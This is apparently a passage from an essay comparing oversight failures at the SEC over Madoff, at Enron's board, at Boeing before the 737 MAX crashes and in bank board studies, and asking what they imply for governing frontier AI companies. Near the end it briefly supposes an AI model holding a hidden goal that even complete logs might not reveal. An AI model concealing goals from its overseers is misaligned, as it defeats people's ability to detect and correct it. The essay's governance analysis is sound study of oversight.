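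- In the other, a financial institution replied that Madoff's account showed no transactions for the period in question. The assistant director in charge did not follow this up.
- In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the clearing agency. Benefits Canada reports that he was "astonished" when they overlooked it.

The Madoff case is the best-documented failure of understanding, because other people drew the right conclusion from less information than the SEC could demand. It comes close to the ideal test, in which an expert and a layman read the same papers. But the comparison is imperfect, because the other firm's employees had money with Madoff, which gave them more reason to look closely, and Kotz's experts already knew he was guilty.

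A lack of will also contributed to the failure. Staff chose not to send the letter because they wanted to save effort. Supervisors discouraged investigators from looking beyond front-running and told them to "keep your eyes on the prize", according to ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says*. The law firm Cooley recounts that someone reminded an examiner how well connected and powerful Madoff was, and that staff later received promotions and top ratings for their work on the case. But the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that financial or other improper ties had influenced the work.

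Information also got lost inside the agency. Two offices examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other's examination until he mentioned it to one of them.

The examiners would have needed only to know which check mattered and to insist on it, without understanding his trading strategy. A later review by the inspector general, reported by HousingWire, found that enforcement staff thought the SEC gave them too little guidance on analysing complaints. A written rule requiring outside confirmation of the trades for every Ponzi complaint might have done as much good as better-qualified examiners. Similarly, OpenAI's staff on call no longer have to understand an alert before they pause a run.

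### Enron's expert directors

Enron, an energy trading company, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on interviews with 13 directors and more than a million pages of subpoenaed documents.

Enron's board was unusually well qualified. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, had been an accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. Another member, Lord Wakeham, was a chartered accountant. Only one of the committee's six members seemed to have limited familiarity with complex accounting.

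In February 1999 Enron's auditor, Andersen, gave the committee a one-page list of accounting issues, each with at least one "high" risk rating. An Andersen partner wrote in his notes for the meeting that many of the practices "push limits", and a lawyer for one of his colleagues later confirmed that the committee had heard this. No director objected or asked for a second opinion. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

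Jaedicke did not remember the phrase. He testified that the auditors usually said they were comfortable with the transactions when directors asked them in private. Andersen faced a criminal trial in 2002, which gave its people a motive to say they had warned the board. But the one-page list survives, so the evidence does not depend only on their memories.

Later in 1999 the board let the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up and run a private fund that would do business with Enron. Directors needed no knowledge of accounting to question this. Fastow would in effect represent both sides in the fund's deals with Enron, and he knew more than almost anyone about what Enron's assets were worth. Directors received the proposal by fax three days before a one-hour meeting that also dealt with a stock split, a corporate jet and a power plant. They approved two more such funds over the following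 16 months.

An Andersen accountant had asked why "any director in his or her right mind" would agree to this. The partner in charge of the Enron account said he couldn't agree more, but he was willing to go ahead if the board approved. The directors were reassured by Andersen's approval. The board and Andersen each relied on the other to do the checking, much as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

In 2000 the board also approved three transactions, called Raptors, that were supposed to protect Enron against falls in the value of its investments. The protection depended on the value of Enron's own shares, so it would fail if the investments and the share price fell together. Enron ended the Raptors in the autumn of 2001. It took a charge of about $710 million against its earnings and, because of an accounting error, cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

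Enron's directors told the Senate that management had deceived them, and in part it had. They never heard that Andersen's partners had debated whether to drop Enron as a client, and they did not see the letter in which an employee, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman that the company might "implode" in accounting scandals. Herbert Winokur, who had chaired the finance committee, said that nobody could criticise directors for failing to fix problems that others had hidden from them.

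But the directors had not looked very hard. The audit committee spent 15 to 30 minutes a year reviewing Enron's deals with Fastow's funds, from a list one or two pages long, and never asked for the short approval forms behind it. The 2001 list named four Raptors, although the directors later insisted they had known of only three. Management told the finance committee that the expected return on one fund was about 18%, while Fastow claimed 69% in his first annual report to his own investors. No director asked to see that report, and one who was mailed a fund's sales document threw it away unread.

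Money may explain some of this. Enron's directors earned about $350,000 a year, more than twice the average at large American companies. They were paid partly in stock options, which gain value when the share price rises but cost the holder nothing when it falls. A majority of the outside directors had other financial ties to the company, which paid one of them $493,914 for consulting in 2000 alone. The expert witnesses thought such ties made directors reluctant to challenge management. The Senate report does not prove that money changed any particular vote, and trust could have had the same effect. Directors described their relations as harmonious and recalled only two occasions when anyone had voted against the majority.

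Robert Campbell, an expert witness and former head of the oil company Sunoco, said he would have voted against Fastow's request and resigned if the board had overruled him. He spoke with hindsight, but he objected to the conflict of interest, which the directors knew about from the start.

The subcommittee recommended that the chair of every audit committee have expertise in accounting or financial management, which the chair of Enron's audit committee already had. Two of its other recommendations, a ban on deals with businesses run by senior executives and stricter limits on directors' financial ties, were much closer to what had gone wrong at Enron.

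### Boeing before and between two crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated and published its findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). When it announced the report, the committee quoted the central conclusion, which attributes the crashes to engineers' technical assumptions, management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the main causes the inquiry identified, including production pressure, faulty design assumptions and a culture of concealment.

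Boeing's engineers misjudged the aircraft despite their expertise, so the failure of understanding began far below the board. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, which is a reason for some caution. It also deals more with Boeing's management and the FAA than with the company's directors.

The main source on Boeing's directors is a lawsuit that shareholders brought in Delaware's Court of Chancery. In this type of suit, known as a Caremark claim, shareholders must show that directors either made no real effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks or had one and consciously ignored its warnings. In September 2021 the court let most of the case proceed. The D&O Diary (2021) reports that the shareholders had sufficiently alleged both that the board had no mechanisms for overseeing safety before the first crash and that it ignored red flags between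 the first crash and the second.

These were separate failures. On this account, the directors lacked safety information before the first crash because they had no regular process for requesting it, so management did not have to hide safety reports from them. An aviation engineer on the board would probably have noticed this gap, but a director who had run a hospital or a chemical plant might have noticed it too. The board lacked governance skill, or enough interest in safety to use it. According to JD Supra, the shareholders alleged that it had concentrated on rapid production instead.

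After the first crash, the directors knew that a new aircraft had killed 189 people. If they ignored warnings after that, the more likely cause was weak will or a misreading of the evidence. The published summaries of the ruling don't describe any minutes that would show which it was.

The ruling has limits as evidence. It came at an early stage, when a judge has to treat the shareholders' factual allegations as true, and the case never reached trial because the parties settled for $237.5 million. According to the law firm Weil (2021), the court also thought it reasonable to infer that any favourable fact missing from the documents Boeing had produced did not exist. A board that had discussed safety only by telephone would therefore appear not to have discussed it at all. The court dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative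 Litigation*.

The decision may still change how directors behave. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) places it in a series of recent cases in which directors faced possible personal liability after product safety disasters. That gives directors a selfish reason to ask for bad news. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies too, but the duty protects the company and its shareholders. If a release harmed the public but made money for the company, shareholders might have nothing to sue over.

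### Two studies of bank boards

Two studies of the 2007–2009 financial crisis examined whether expert boards do better on average, which individual cases cannot show. Their results seem at first to conflict.

Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime crisis and board (in-) competence*, examined the biographies of 592 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. According to VoxEU, they scored each person on 14 yes-or-no questions: three about education, six about finance experience and five about management experience. Each "yes" earned a point, and a board's score was the average of its members' scores. Banks whose boards had less competence in finance tended to lose more in the crisis.

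State-owned banks did especially badly. According to INSEAD Knowledge, their average losses were about three times those of private banks, whose boards scored about three times as high on financial competence. Many of the state banks' directors were political appointees, who typically had no banking experience.

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with a larger share of financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis. These banks performed slightly better in those years and much worse during the crisis. The definition of the measure comes from a 2010 draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, which covers 2003 to 2008. The draft also found that banks with more experts had lower stock returns during the crisis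 and a larger fall in market value relative to the cost of replacing their assets. The effect was stronger at larger banks.

Both findings can be true, because the studies compared different kinds of boards. The German research largely compared directors who knew something about banking with directors who knew almost nothing. A board that knew almost nothing could hardly question what its managers were buying. The American research compared boards with more and fewer financial specialists, and even those with few probably included experienced businesspeople. Some financial knowledge may be essential, but the value of more depends on what directors use it for.

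American bank directors worked for shareholders, who can gain from risks that are bad for everyone else. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and owes $95 million, so its shareholders own $5 million. It can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $20 million. The bet loses $5 million on average, but it leaves the shareholders with either $15 million or nothing. That averages $7.5 million, which is $2.5 million more than they started with. If the bet fails, lenders or taxpayers cover the remaining $15 million of the loss. A director who understands this and serves shareholders faithfully will vote for the bet.

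Minton and colleagues similarly interpret the extra risk as consistent with maximising shareholders' value, given what people knew beforehand. They rule out one alternative explanation, that powerful chief executives had picked compliant experts to approve their plans. But banks that already wanted to take more risk may have recruited experts to help them do it, in which case expertise did not cause the extra risk.

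The German result has its own weakness. State-owned banks differed from private ones in much more than their boards, including their owners, political obligations and perhaps their investments. With only 29 banks, it is hard to separate the effect of an inexperienced board from that of state ownership.

A third study, *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015), complicates the reconciliation. It examined 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany between 2004 and 2009 and found that banks with more financial expertise on their boards took more risk and performed no better. So the difference is not simply between Germany and America. If a minimum of knowledge were all that mattered, we would expect expertise to have helped at small regional banks too. Froneberg and colleagues suspect that the entrepreneurs on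 these boards were overconfident.

Hau maintains his view in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, written with Radach and Thum. They write that research in many countries has since confirmed the link between competent boards and banks' performance. They also find that board competence in Germany has improved only slightly despite new legislation, and that public banks still lag behind.

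The studies give much stronger support for requiring directors to have a minimum level of knowledge than for recruiting as many experts as possible. Directors of an AI company who can't understand a safety report would resemble the German political appointees, while directors who understand it fully but want the share price to rise would be closer to the American experts.

### Which condition failed in each case

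| Case | Information | Understanding | Will | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC and Madoff | Plentiful, but offices did not share it | Main failure | Weak in places | Ample |
| Enron's board | Enough to object, though management withheld a good deal | Strong | Main failure | Ample |
| Boeing's board before the first crash | Main failure, as alleged | Untested | Little interest in safety, as alleged | Ample |
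| Boeing's board between the crashes | Warnings available, as alleged | Unclear | Likely failure, as alleged | Ample |
| German state-owned banks | Unknown | Likely failure | Unknown | Unknown |
| American banks with expert boards | Unknown | Strong | Directed at shareholders' returns | Unknown |

Enron was a failure of will more than of expertise, though this is a judgement. The conflict of interest in Fastow's fund was obvious to people with less training than the directors, and in 2002, knowing how it had ended, the directors still defended their decision to approve it. Directors who approve such a fund have arguably not really understood it, but more expertise would hardly have helped people who saw the problem and did not think it important.

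Lack of power is not the main failure in any row, whereas it was for OpenAI's board in 2023. The SEC could demand records, and Enron's directors could have turned Fastow down. But none of these overseers tried to stop something important and failed, so their power went largely untested. If Enron's board had dismissed the company's managers in 1999, when the share price was high and investors admired them, it might have faced a revolt, as OpenAI's board did.

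### How far these industries resemble frontier AI

Each of these industries had regulators with legal powers, and the regulators failed too. The SEC missed Madoff, and the House committee judged the FAA's oversight of Boeing grossly insufficient. These cases are therefore weak evidence that a regulator alone would solve the problem in AI.

Overseers in finance and aviation also had records that were independent of the company. A clearing agency's records would have shown whether Madoff had traded. An AI company's logs mostly sit on its own computers, so outsiders usually learn what a model did only if the company shows them or the model attacks someone who also keeps logs. Even complete logs might not reveal a model's hidden goal, so expertise could matter more in AI than it did in the Madoff case, where one letter might have been enough to expose the fraud.

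Accounting and aircraft certification also had settled standards. Andersen could tell Enron's directors that a practice was close to the limit of what was acceptable because everyone roughly agreed on that limit. Safety frameworks for AI are only a few years old, and the companies that wrote them keep revising them. The rules that applied to Enron were partly unsettled too. Notes on a 2001 presentation to the audit committee record that accounting rules had "not kept up" with the company's practices and needed some interpretation. The directors left that interpretation to management and to an auditor that Enron paid about $52 million a year.

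Air crashes and bank losses gave investigators something definite to explain. Nobody disputes that a crash happened, and a second one soon afterwards makes the first much harder to dismiss. Bank losses are measured in money, so economists can compare them. A dangerous AI model might cause many small incidents that companies classify differently, or one catastrophe with no smaller accident before it.

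Boeing's engineers could not have quickly moved to a competitor and built the 737 MAX there. AI researchers are more mobile, as OpenAI's board found in 2023, so evidence from older industries may understate how often a frontier AI company's board would lose if it tried to act.

Official inquiries also begin with disasters, so they are biased toward failures, as is the public record on AI. The bank studies are less biased in this way because they include banks that came through the crisis comparatively well.
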